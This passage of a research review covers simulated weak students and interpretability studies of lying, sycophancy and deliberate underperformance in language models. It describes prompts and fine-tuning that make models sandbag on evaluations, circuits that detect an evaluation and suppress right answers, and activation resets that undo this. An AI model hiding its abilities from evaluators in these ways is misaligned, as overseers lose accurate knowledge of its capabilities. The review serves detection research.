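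The spread of scores was wrong too. Real pupils range from very weak to excellent, while nearly every simulated pupil was excellent. The distance between two distributions was measured on a scale where 0 means they are identical. The two halves of the real pupils were 0.006 apart, while the models were 0.63 to 0.77 away from the real pupils. A program that guessed at random was closer to the real pupils than any of the models, at 0.52.

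Because the prompt may have been too mild, Balog and Bakken told two models to play a below-average reader who gets only 65 to 70% of questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama-3.3-70B still scored about 96%, almost exactly the same as before. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's score came within about 7 points of the pupils' average, which means it fell by at least 21 points.

Gemini's weak reader made roughly as many mistakes as the pupils, but mostly on different questions. The difficulty of each question for the weak reader correlated with its difficulty for the real pupils at 0.34, up from 0.29 with the milder prompt. Two halves of the real pupils correlated with each other at 0.90. Random guessing correlated with the pupils at 0.41, presumably because a guesser, like a child, does worse on questions where several boxes must be ticked correctly than on true-or-false questions.

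Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' average by restricting what the model could read, much as Zhang did. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. The gap fell from 28 points to 4 for Llama and from 29 to 3 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four that the model picked as most important, so the amount of information seems to matter more than which facts are kept.

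Both models still scored 24 points too high when they saw the question before picking their facts and could keep only two, because they could pick the facts the answer needed. The errors matched the pupils' better with this method (a correlation of about 0.45) than with the four-fact method (about 0.30), but neither correlation is close to 0.90. A child who misses a question may have misunderstood a word or lost interest, whereas the restricted model has accurate notes that leave something out. Balog and Bakken claim only that less information brings the results closer to the pupils', not that they reproduced how a child reads.

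### Telling a model which grade it is in

Grade prompts work better in some other models, at least if the goal is the right score. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, 489 multiple-choice questions from a national test in the United States. They placed models and pupils on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the probability of a right answer is

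$$P = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the person or model and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability is one half. The average pupil has $\theta = 0$, which is the 50th percentile. The table gives some of the models' percentiles when they play no character and when they are prompted to be an average pupil in the grade.

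| Model and test | No character | Average pupil |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, grade 4 mathematics | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, grade 4 reading | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Mistral-7B, grade 12 reading | 83.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, grade 4 mathematics | 89.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, grade 8 mathematics | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade 4 reading | 98.2 | 5.2 |

Averaged over the 11 models, the prompts brought scores closer to the average pupil's in every grade and both subjects, but no single model matched the average pupil in all of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within about 5 points of the average fourth-grader in mathematics, and Mistral-7B came within about 6 points of the average twelfth-grader in reading. o3-mini's scores hardly changed, while Qwen2.5-7B fell so far below the average pupil that it scored close to random guessing, which would put a pupil at about the 4th percentile on that test.

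A percentile near 50 is also weak evidence of what kinds of mistakes a language model makes. In the Rasch model, two test-takers who answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, whichever ones they got right. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore score at the 45th percentile while missing questions that most children find easy.

The most detailed of the three prompts that Srivatsa and colleagues tried had the largest effect on scores. With this prompt, the model is supposed to consider first whether an average pupil would get the question right. If so, it should answer correctly, and if not, it should give the wrong answer that such a pupil would most likely choose. To do this, the model needs to know the right answers to the questions the pupil should get right, and which options are wrong for the rest. So when the model gets a realistic score with this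 prompt, it may well have used knowledge that the pupil lacks.

A model might play a weak pupil badly because it cannot keep its own skill out of the answer, or because it has a poor idea of what weak pupils find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, provide evidence that the second reason matters. They asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5, to estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, language and college admission exams whose real difficulty was known. The estimates correlated with the real values at only 0.28 on average. The models underestimated the difficulty, and their estimates agreed with each other more than with the human results.

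Averaging a model's estimates with and without weak, average and strong student characters raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and for GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47. GPT-5's improvement suggests that some models know more about students' difficulties than their default estimates show, though still far from enough to predict which questions a particular weak student would miss. When the models took the exams themselves, questions that people found hard were often trivial for them. Li, Chen and colleagues report that this was still largely true when the prompt described a weak student.

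### A pupil with one wrong rule

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by giving the character an exact misconception. One of the simulated pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. For 325 − 74 he gets 351 instead of 251. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, he should have said 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295.

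This is clearer evidence of a leak than a high test score. A child might get a reading question right by luck or because it was easy, but the wrong rule can't produce 295. About two thirds of the violations in this task were like this one, with the character showing knowledge or using a method that he shouldn't have. In another 12%, he recognised his own mistake or learned from the teacher when he should have kept his misconception. Some simulated pupils instead couldn't do things that their description said they could, so a departure from the character isn't always a leak.

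The researchers chose these conversations because each contained at least one violation, so the counts don't measure how often such pupils leak in general. They also generated new replies at the points where a leak had occurred. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played this pupil, broke character again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70 to 90% of the time when also given the preceding conversation. A quiz of separate questions would therefore have made the character look more reliable than he was in a lesson. More capable models generally broke character less often, but extra reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single questions than it did without reasoning, but worse in conversation.

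A character can also be a weaker computer system, the case that matters most for sandbagging. Prompting alone may have little effect, as in Cacioli's tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to imitate a weaker one were hard to recognise from their outputs.

### What the outputs can settle

When Zhang changes the hidden object and the replies change with it, the object must have affected what the characters said, because nothing else in the scene was different. This shows that the knowledge was used, in the earlier sense, across the replies taken together, though any one character who mentions the warehouse may have made a lucky guess. The answer 295 is stronger evidence about a single run, since the model would be very unlikely to give it without subtracting.

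A successful portrayal of a weaker character is much less informative than a failed one. Suppose the simulated pupil answers 315, as he should. The model may have applied the pupil's wrong rule column by column without ever computing the correct answer, 295. Or it may have computed 295, treated it as the answer to avoid, and then applied the rule. A teacher would see 315 in both cases and couldn't tell which had happened.

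Zhang's measure has the same limitation. A bystander who says "I couldn't make it out" scores 0 whether or not the model translated the Spanish, so GPT-6 Sol's near-zero scores don't show whether it did.

A researcher can rule out use of the secret without looking inside the model only if a program has removed the Spanish sentence from the input and nothing else reveals it. This conclusion rests on the input alone, however the character performs. Removing text from the input doesn't remove knowledge in the weights, so finding out how the model arrived at 315 requires looking inside the model during the run.

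## Evidence that the right answer is formed and then overturned

The simulated pupil could arrive at 315 through late suppression, in which earlier layers form the right answer and later layers overturn it. To show that this happens, a researcher has to find the right answer partway through a run that ends in a wrong one, and then show that something later in the run keeps it out of the output. Most of the experiments study models that copy false examples, lie on request or avoid a forbidden word. None studies a model playing someone ignorant, so they provide only limited evidence about the pupil.

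### False examples

Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts with up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item to label. In the false version, they swapped the labels consistently, so every positive review, for instance, was labelled negative. They tested 11 models on 14 text datasets and used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false labels. Then the two curves split at a "critical layer", after which accuracy kept rising with true labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. On all but one dataset, GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was better than its final answer.

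Attention in the later layers seems to cause most of the drop in accuracy. With false labels, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 37.4%. Switching off attention after layer 16 raised this to 47.6%, while switching off the MLPs there raised it only to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", attention heads that attend to similar earlier examples and copy their false labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of all the model's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false labels by 38.9% on average and hardly changed accuracy with true labels.

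The effect is real but partial. When GPT-J was given false labels, cutting out everything after layer 16 brought its average accuracy to 47.7%, compared with 65.5% with true labels. That recovers about 37% of the lost accuracy. In the larger GPT-NeoX, cutting out the late layers gained 0.9 points, less than the standard error. The late heads also copy labels from the prompt, but a prompt that describes a ten-year-old contains no wrong answers to copy.

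### A model told to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used direct instructions to lie instead of false examples. They asked the 80-layer Llama-2-70B-chat whether simple statements were true or false. So that wrong answers wouldn't come from ignorance, they kept only statements that a much smaller version of the model judged correctly and confidently. Accuracy was over 95% with the best honest prompts and often under 5% with the best lying prompts, while guessing would give 50%.

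Getting the model to lie took some work. At first it tended to say "False" whatever the statement was, which the researchers fixed by writing the start of its answer for it, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". Even an explicit request to reverse the answer doesn't reliably produce a reversal. One prompt told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, but it mostly had no effect, and the model still got 81 to 91% of the scientific facts right.

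The researchers then trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, using the output of each attention head at the last position of the input. They trained some probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of these probes still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many were right only about 10% of the time, which is far below chance and so means the information is still there but reversed.

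The probes' weights tell the same story. If $w_H$ holds the weights of a probe trained on honest runs and $w_L$ those of one trained on lying runs, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w_H, w_L) = \frac{w_H \cdot w_L}{\lVert w_H \rVert \, \lVert w_L \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity was high for many heads before layer 23 and strongly negative for many after it.

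Campbell and colleagues then used activation patching, copying the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run on the same statement, five layers at a time, over the last 25 positions of the text. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. By leaving out one head at a time, they found that the effect depended on 46 of the 320 heads in those layers. Patching only these 46 raised accuracy to 83%, more than patching all 320 did, perhaps because some of the others counteracted the change. In that test, accuracy was 4.4% in the unpatched lying run and 96.2% in the honest run, so patching closed about 86% of the gap. Copying the outputs of the same heads from the lying run into the honest one cut honest accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5%.

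### Why this looks like an estimate and then a negation

Take the statement "The chemical symbol for potassium is K", which is true. The results suggest the following account of a run in which the model calls it false:

1. The model scores far below chance, so lying runs must use information about which statements are true.
2. Until about layer 23, a probe trained on honest runs also works on lying runs. Both runs therefore mark the potassium statement as true, and in much the same way.
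3. After that, the lying run marks it as an honest run would mark a false statement.
4. Restoring the honest outputs of a few heads in layers 19 to 23 usually brings back the answer "True".

The simplest explanation, which Campbell and colleagues propose, is that the model estimates whether the statement is true and then, around layers 19 to 23, negates the estimate because of the instruction to lie.

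Step 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some reversal was bound to appear. The last layers must represent the word the model is about to produce, and in a successful lie that word is "False" exactly when the statement is true. A probe on those layers would therefore reverse however the model arrived at its lie. But Campbell and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention adds directly to the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". Layers before 40 added almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 added most of it. So the reversal appears well before the model writes its answer, and it probably isn't just the output word showing up early.

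Step 4 is ambiguous too. The copied outputs might carry the truth value of the statement, a trace of the instruction to be honest, or a first version of the answer, and Campbell and colleagues don't determine which. If they carry only the instruction, the patch shows where the instruction takes effect, but not that the model had formed the right answer by then.

The probes showed the reversal at the last position of the text, but patching the 46 heads at that position alone raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 8.8%. Patching them at the last five positions raised it to 35%, and at the last 15 to 70%. Much of what decides the answer must therefore happen at earlier positions, which these probes didn't cover.

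### The same reversal in a newer model

*Interpretability of LLM Deception* extended this kind of work to 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and describes three stages in their internal states as they lie. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, examined the reversal more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed a truth direction at each layer, separately for honest and lying runs, by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones. The two directions start out nearly parallel, begin to separate around layer 9 of 32 and end up nearly opposite. The pattern held across a wide range of wordings drawn from 156 prompts that asked for false answers.

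Their patching experiment helps with the ambiguity in step 4. They copied head outputs from lying runs into honest ones, using an average over many statements instead of the output for the same statement. Averaging should remove most of the information about which statements are true and keep what the lying runs have in common, which is mainly the instruction. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads produced most of the shift towards lying, and the truth direction turned as well. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing.

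This suggests that a few heads pass on the instruction to lie, and that the model then applies it to the honest run's own estimate of truth. The result fits "estimate, then negate" better than the idea that the patch carries over a finished answer. Yang and colleagues more cautiously conclude that the turning and the lying have a common cause, and say they haven't shown that the turning produces the lie.

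The turning also occurs without deception. Yang and colleagues asked the model where an object was from another person's point of view, so that left and right swapped, and the direction separating left from right turned in the same way. The reversal may therefore be a general way of converting an answer into its opposite.

That would limit how much it explains. "True" and "left" each have one opposite, but B on a four-option question doesn't. Reversing the mark on B can lead the model to avoid B, but something else has to determine whether it picks P, Po or Pt.

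### A word the model must not say

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied prompts where the right answer is a single word that the model is told not to use. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is", each with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. With the instruction, the model's most probable answer still contained the forbidden word on 624 prompts.

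The most useful prompts here are those where the model obeyed the instruction not to say a word that would otherwise have had a probability of at least 80%, because it had to keep a likely answer out of its output. Measured with the logit lens, the word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 (the layers run from 0 to 27) and then rose, whether or not the prompt forbade the word. With the instruction, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell, ending at 22% on average, compared with 93% without the instruction. On prompts where the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising and reached 86%.

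Rana then copied the state at the answer position from the plain run into the run with the instruction. For a set of prompts where the model obeyed, doing this after the last layer raised the word's probability by an average of 0.38. The state after the last layer determines the output, so this increase was guaranteed and equals the average difference in the word's probability between the two runs.

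Copying the plain state after layer 26 raised the word's probability by 0.24, but copying it after layer 24 or 25 raised it by at most 0.07, even though the instruction had never affected the copied state. The last two layers must have kept the probability down, since the instruction can still reach them from other positions in the text. So at least four fifths of the suppression at the answer position depends on those two layers. This is stronger evidence for late suppression than the lens curves, because it comes from changing the run.

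However, it doesn't show that the model had worked out the capital of France. The word "Paris" may appear in the later layers only because the instruction contains it. In 27% of the cases where the model disobeyed, naming the word had made the model more likely to say it. An instruction to play a child doesn't contain the answer. Rana also tested only one model.

### Neurons that push down the right letter

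*How Language Models Learn to Deceive*, a short project summary, describes two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B, that were fine-tuned to do badly on multiple-choice evaluations and perform normally elsewhere. It reports a three-stage circuit in which attention heads detect that the input looks like an evaluation, MLP layers read the right answer from the residual stream and lower its score, and the output then diverges from the right answer.

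Individual neurons in these MLP layers specialise in particular answer letters. For example, one becomes active when B is the right answer and lowers B's score. Switching off three MLP layers raised accuracy on evaluations by 79 percentage points without harming the model's normal performance. The neurons kept working on question templates that the models hadn't seen.

This is almost exactly what late suppression predicts, and unlike a simple reversal, this mechanism would work with four options. If a neuron responds only when its letter is right, the model must have identified the right letter before that point. But the study is small (180 test items in the switching-off experiment), and its models were trained to behave this way. Fine-tuning can create a part of the network that only suppresses right answers, and a model that has only been given a persona prompt may not have such a part.

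### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

The probe results are limited because a model may not use the information a probe can read. Campbell and colleagues partly checked for this by erasing that information, changing the internal states just enough that no linear probe could tell true statements from false ones. They did this to five layers at a time, over the last 15 positions. Accuracy changed most when they erased the information from layers 19 to 23 or from layers 25 to 29. Erasing it in most other places made little difference, although probes could read the truth there too.

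The truth information around the reversal seems to matter for the answer. Erasure may also remove other things, but it identifies the same place as patching, and the two methods could easily have given different results.

Related evidence comes from sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports that in each of twelve models, the same few attention heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement by itself and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed (69% to 70%).

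Agreement rises so much when the signal is silenced that the signal clearly helps the model disagree. Pandey also claims that models which agree have noticed the error. That claim requires the signal to be present in the runs that end in agreement, which the silencing result alone doesn't establish.

### Letter counting, where nobody asks for a wrong answer

Late suppression also occurs when no prompt asks a model to pretend, so it doesn't by itself show pretence. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report it in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, where they asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, whatever the word.

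Yet a probe on the word's last token could read the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including when the model answered wrongly. The logit lens suggested that the last layers then pushed the models towards their usual answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the usual answer by about 30%. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

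If this is right, late suppression in a persona run wouldn't show that the character caused it. The researcher would have to compare the run with one without a persona prompt.

The evidence that the right count was ever ahead is thinner than the title suggests, though. Datta and colleagues measure suppression as

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{observed}) - P(\text{correct}),$$

the probability of the answer that the model gives minus that of the right answer. This can grow when nothing pushes the right answer down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middle layer gives 1% each to "1" and to "2", where 2 is correct, and that the last layer gives them 60% and 25%. The gap grows from 0 to 35 points, although the right answer has become 25 times as likely.

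The probe could also be counting the letters itself, since a word's internal state may contain its spelling and the probe was trained to count one letter. Datta and colleagues kept training and test words separate, so the probe can't have memorised the words. But they used no control task, such as checking how well the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels. The probe did worse at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B it stayed below 80% there, so some of the information may never have reached that position.

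One patching result does point to suppression in the strict sense. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, copying in one attention head's output from a clean run made the answer worse. The last layers may well do some suppressing, but it is hard to tell from this result how many of the wrong counts it causes.

Other ordinary errors show different patterns. Yang and colleagues compared statements that the model reliably judged correctly with ones that it reliably got wrong. Among the statements it got wrong, true and false ones separated less clearly, and the model had no stable truth direction that could turn. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found that when a model answers a multiple-choice question wrongly, later layers do overwrite a correct choice from the middle layers. But the main sign of an error was that the attention heads in the last third of the model did not converge on any one option,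 so a late failure is not always an active push against the right answer.

### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

The inference from a right answer in the middle to a suppressed answer at the end assumes that middle layers are a good place to find what the model has worked out. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, gives a reason to doubt this. Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts that differ only in something that flips the right answer, such as a "not". Each pair has the same two candidate answers. At every layer $\ell$ the study takes the score of one candidate minus the score of the other, in each context, and then subtracts:

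$$\text{DiD}(\ell) = \text{margin}_a(\ell) - \text{margin}_b(\ell).$$

The subtraction cancels any general preference for one of the two words, leaving only the effect of the "not". If the first candidate is right in context $a$ and the second in context $b$, the value should be positive.

At the last layer, the 17 models got at least 97% of pairs right. In the middle layers, many of them leaned towards the wrong answer, and only later layers corrected it. When Deng weakened the last 15% of the layers in Qwen2.5-7B, errors were more common on items where the middle layers had leaned further towards the wrong answer, as this account predicts. On a second set of pairs, about who did what to whom, the model's answer changed on 29% of the items with a large wrong lean and 3% of those with a small one.

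For such sentences, the right answer forms only in the late layers. If a persona prompt merely stopped that step, the model would make the same mistake as in late suppression, but without ever having formed the right answer.

A late change of answer is hard to interpret without knowing its direction. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studied models that read both images and text. When the two conflicted and the model answered wrongly, the late layers had usually shifted towards the text. But changes of similar size occurred at similar depths when the model answered correctly, and there they seemed to refine the answer. Using the middle layer's prediction instead would lose these improvements.

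Deng also shows that the logit lens can badly misread the middle layers. To check the lens, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and looked at which answer the model then gave. In Llama, the lean toward the wrong answer measured 0.72 with the lens but only 0.023 with the copied states. Using a tuned lens didn't settle the matter, because the result depended on its training data. The lean shrank with a lens trained on the same kind of sentences but returned with one trained on general text.

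Other readings of middle layers can be just as misleading. In one model that *Listening to the Wise Few* examined, up to 25 of the 28 attention heads in a layer a little before the middle favoured the option "I don't know", whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Someone who read only that layer would have concluded that the model didn't know answers it was about to get right.

Even when the lens is the right tool, it is easy to implement incorrectly. Rana's first version applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, and its patching reused states that earlier patches had changed. Rana has since corrected both mistakes and rerun every experiment.

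### What survives the objections

These objections weaken the evidence from the lens curves most. A curve in which the right answer rises and then falls suggests where to intervene, but in some models it may be mostly an artefact of the lens. The patching results are less affected because they don't depend on reading a middle layer. Rana's patches show that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suppresses a named word in its last two layers. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, a few heads largely determine whether Llama-2-70B-chat answers honestly or lies.

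These two results may not be the same phenomenon. Layers 26 and 27 are at the very end of Qwen's 28 layers, while layers 19 to 23 are in the first third of Llama-2-70B-chat, long before the layers that write its answer. Before the reversal, these earlier Llama layers form an estimate that the statement is true, but the word "True" may never have been the model's leading answer. "Estimate, then negate" can be correct even if the model never settles on the right answer, so the Llama result is also compatible with early diversion.

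Some direct evidence also supports that alternative. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia. The logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle layers before the model began its answer.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a weak character, since results vary even among prompts that ask for wrong answers. Campbell and colleagues tested the effect of patching their 46 heads under several instructions. When they told the model to answer scientific questions "in a lying manner", it got 2.5% right, and patching the heads raised this to 88%. When they told it to answer "in an inaccurate manner", it also got 2.5% right, but the same patch raised this only to 44%. The two prompts produced the same score but depended on these heads to quite different degrees. A prompt to play a ten-year-old is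 further from lying than either of them.

Overturning every right answer couldn't produce a convincing ten-year-old. The model would have to give the answer to 2 plus 2 but withhold the symbol for potassium, and none of these experiments looked for a part of the model that determines which answers to withhold.

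## Evidence that the instruction acts before an answer is settled

A model that answers "P" to the potassium question may never have favoured K. In early diversion, the model processes the instruction to fail before it settles on an answer, so it forms a wrong answer from the start and the later layers have no right answer to overturn. A method that looks for a fully formed right answer in such a run may find none.

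The main evidence comes from experiments that undo the instruction's effect partway through a run. If the model then answers correctly, the wrong answer wasn't yet fixed at the layer where the researchers intervened.

### Resetting one number in the residual stream

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), Llama-3-8B (32 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers) on four-option school science questions. In the honest condition, the prompt described "a knowledgeable, helpful expert" and asked for the correct option. In the failing condition, it told the model that it was secretly sandbagging and must "deliberately give a WRONG answer while appearing to try".

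They ran 40 questions under both prompts and saved the state at the last position of the input after every layer. At each layer they averaged the honest states and the failing states, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar{h}_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{failing}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{failing}} \rVert}.$$

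Both averages cover the same questions, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what is particular to each question and leaves the average effect of swapping the prompts. A state's position along this direction is a single number, the dot product $h_\ell \cdot v_\ell$. The state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so the other 3,583 hold everything else, including anything the model has computed about the question.

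Tan and colleagues then ran the model on the failing prompt and, after one chosen layer, reset that number to its honest value:

$$h_\ell \mapsto h_\ell + (t_\ell - h_\ell \cdot v_\ell)\, v_\ell,$$

where $t_\ell$ is the average position of the honest states. If a failing state sits at −6, for example, and the honest states average 4, the reset adds 10 units along the direction and changes nothing else. They did this at every position in the text and let the run continue, with the order to fail still in the input.

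They scored the result by recovery, the share of the accuracy gap that the reset closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{reset}} - \text{acc}_{\text{failing}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{honest}} - \text{acc}_{\text{failing}}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 95% right under the honest prompt, 5% under the failing prompt and 86% after the reset. Then $R = (0.86 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.9$.

The target $t_\ell$ is the same for every question, so the reset can't supply the information that the answer is B on one question and D on the next. If accuracy rises to 86%, the model must have computed the individual answers itself, either before or after the reset.

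### Why the reset has to come at the right layer

Tan and colleagues propose that early layers write the intention to fail onto this direction, and that a later layer reads it together with the rest of the state and settles the answer. The answer is then held in the other dimensions and reaches the output without passing through this direction again. They compare this to an exam sheet with a sticky note in the margin that says to fail. At some point the pupil reads the note and writes an answer on the page.

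Suppose, with invented layer numbers, that layers 5 to 12 write the note and layer 20 settles the answer. A reset after layer 8 fails, because layers 9 to 12 write the note again. A reset after layer 15 works, because layer 20 then reads the honest value. A reset after layer 22 comes too late, because erasing the note doesn't change the letter on the page. The layers where a single reset should work are therefore those with

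$$\ell_{\text{last write}} \le \ell \le \ell_{\text{first commit}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{first commit}}$ is the layer whose state the settling step reads.

This rule makes a prediction only if one can locate the settling step without using the resets. For that, Tan and colleagues compared the states of different questions within the failing condition, leaving out the direction itself. At each layer they computed

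$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\text{average distance between states that lead to the same letter}}{\text{average distance between states that lead to different letters}}.$$

A value near 1 means the states show no visible sign of which letter the model will output. When the value drops, the states have begun to group by letter. Tan and colleagues treat the layer with the largest drop as the one that settles the answer.

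### Models told to answer wrongly

Each model was run once in the prompted case. In the table, a reset counts as working if recovery is at least 0.7. The recovery figures come from a single layer, which Tan and colleagues chose using separate questions.

| Model | Honest accuracy | Failing accuracy | Recovery | Layers where a reset works | Estimated settling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 2% | 0.90 | 14–19 | 20 |
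| Llama-3-8B | 93% | 14% | 0.92 | 10–16 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 87% | 7% | 0.85 | 11–14 | 28 |

In Qwen and Llama, the resets stop working exactly where the rule says they should, one layer before the estimated settling. This is good support for early diversion, since the two measurements are quite different. In Qwen, the lower end fits too, because the writing onto the direction peaks at layer 14. (The search covered only the upper two thirds of the layers, so Llama's range may extend below layer 10.)

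Mistral doesn't fit the pattern, because resets stop working after layer 14 although the estimate puts the settling step at layer 28. The answer may settle gradually, with the largest drop in the ratio marking only the last stage. If so, the ratio is a poor guide to when settling begins.

The effect also carried over when Tan and colleagues kept the same directions and layers but used OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. Recovery in the prompted runs was 0.66 for Qwen, 0.70 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. The Qwen and Llama results are clearly weaker, though recovery at other layers was still at least 0.84.

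Models also settle on an answer abruptly when they aren't told to fail. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens on four models, with 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. The top-scoring letter was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, up to a certain layer, where accuracy jumped. In a Qwen model answering common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and ended at 86%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the jump came at layer 18 of 32 on three of the four tests, close to the layer 17 that Tan and colleagues estimated by another method for the older Llama-3-8B.

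If the two Llama models behave alike, every reset that works in the prompted run comes before the point where even an honest run selects a letter. But a model may compute that K is the symbol for potassium well before it connects K with the letter B, so it may already have identified the right option while its choice of letter is still at chance.

### Trained locks

Tan and colleagues also trained models to fail. They fine-tuned some on 240 questions, each shown once with a password and a right answer and once without the password and with a wrong answer. They trained others with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers by default but wrong answers when the prompt contained a cue such as "EVALUATION IN PROGRESS". Five training runs per model and method, plus the three prompted cases, made 33 runs in total. A single reset worked in 28 of them, and the median recovery across all 33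 was 0.96.

The layer with the largest write onto the direction predicted the best layer for a reset quite well (correlation 0.84). The estimated settling layer was a less reliable guide. Resets stopped working immediately before it in 10 of the 28 successful runs, but still worked after it in 13 others, sometimes much later.

The clearest exceptions are three Mistral models with password locks. Their estimated settling step is layer 16 or 19, but a reset worked only at layers 27 and 28 in two of them and only at layer 30 of 32 in the third. In that third model, applying the same shift for every question restored all the right answers with only two layers left, so the failing run must already have contained nearly everything needed to produce them. This looks much more like late suppression than early diversion.

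The ratio would have missed this if a model's wrong answers followed a fixed pattern. For example, the model might say B whenever A is right, C whenever B is right, and so on. States that group by the right letter would then also group by the wrong letter the model will output. The ratio drops in the same way for both groupings, so it can't show which letter the states represent.

In ten of the 15 locks trained with reinforcement learning, the model answered every test question with the same letter when the cue was present, and so scored about 25%. Cacioli saw a milder form of this in Llama-3-8B, which shifted towards certain answer positions when told to underperform. A single reset still closed at least 91% of the gap in nine of the ten single-letter runs.

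### Models that resist the reset

The resets failed in all 15 further runs, in which Tan and colleagues first gave the models an ordinary password lock and then applied circuit breaking, a method that retrains a model to push its internal states away from their original values. Circuit breaking acted on the middle layers whenever the password was absent. Median recovery was between 0.01 and 0.05, and resetting a single layer did not work in any run.

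The proposed explanation is that each of these layers changes the whole state, so no layer comes after the last write and before the first step towards an answer. On this account, erasing one piece of stored information can't help, because every layer also changes the rest of the state. A second intervention let the attention layers read stored information from the password as if it were in the prompt. This restored full accuracy, so the weights still held the capability.

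A companion paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), also reports that circuit breaking defeats the reset. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and an ordinary password lock, the researchers moved the state along the direction in small steps from its failing value to its honest value. Accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way along, rose steeply there, and then levelled off. The later layers seem to respond to the position like a switch with a threshold, at least in that model.

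### More than one direction works

The instruction's effect is probably more complex than a single note in the margin. In a follow-up, *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for a shift that would restore the answers without using any honest run. Using up to 40 questions with known answers, they computed one vector that moved the models' scores towards the right letters when added to every question's state at one layer. They then used the average shifted state as the target for a reset on new questions.

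The test used the same three models, each once with a prompt that ordered wrong answers and once with a password lock. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy on new questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest models. The new directions were almost at right angles to the honest-minus-failing directions, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. In three of the six cases, the two directions gave accuracies within four points of each other at the same layer. On two password locks, the new direction reached 72% and 82%, while the honest-minus-failing direction stayed at or below 3% at every layer.

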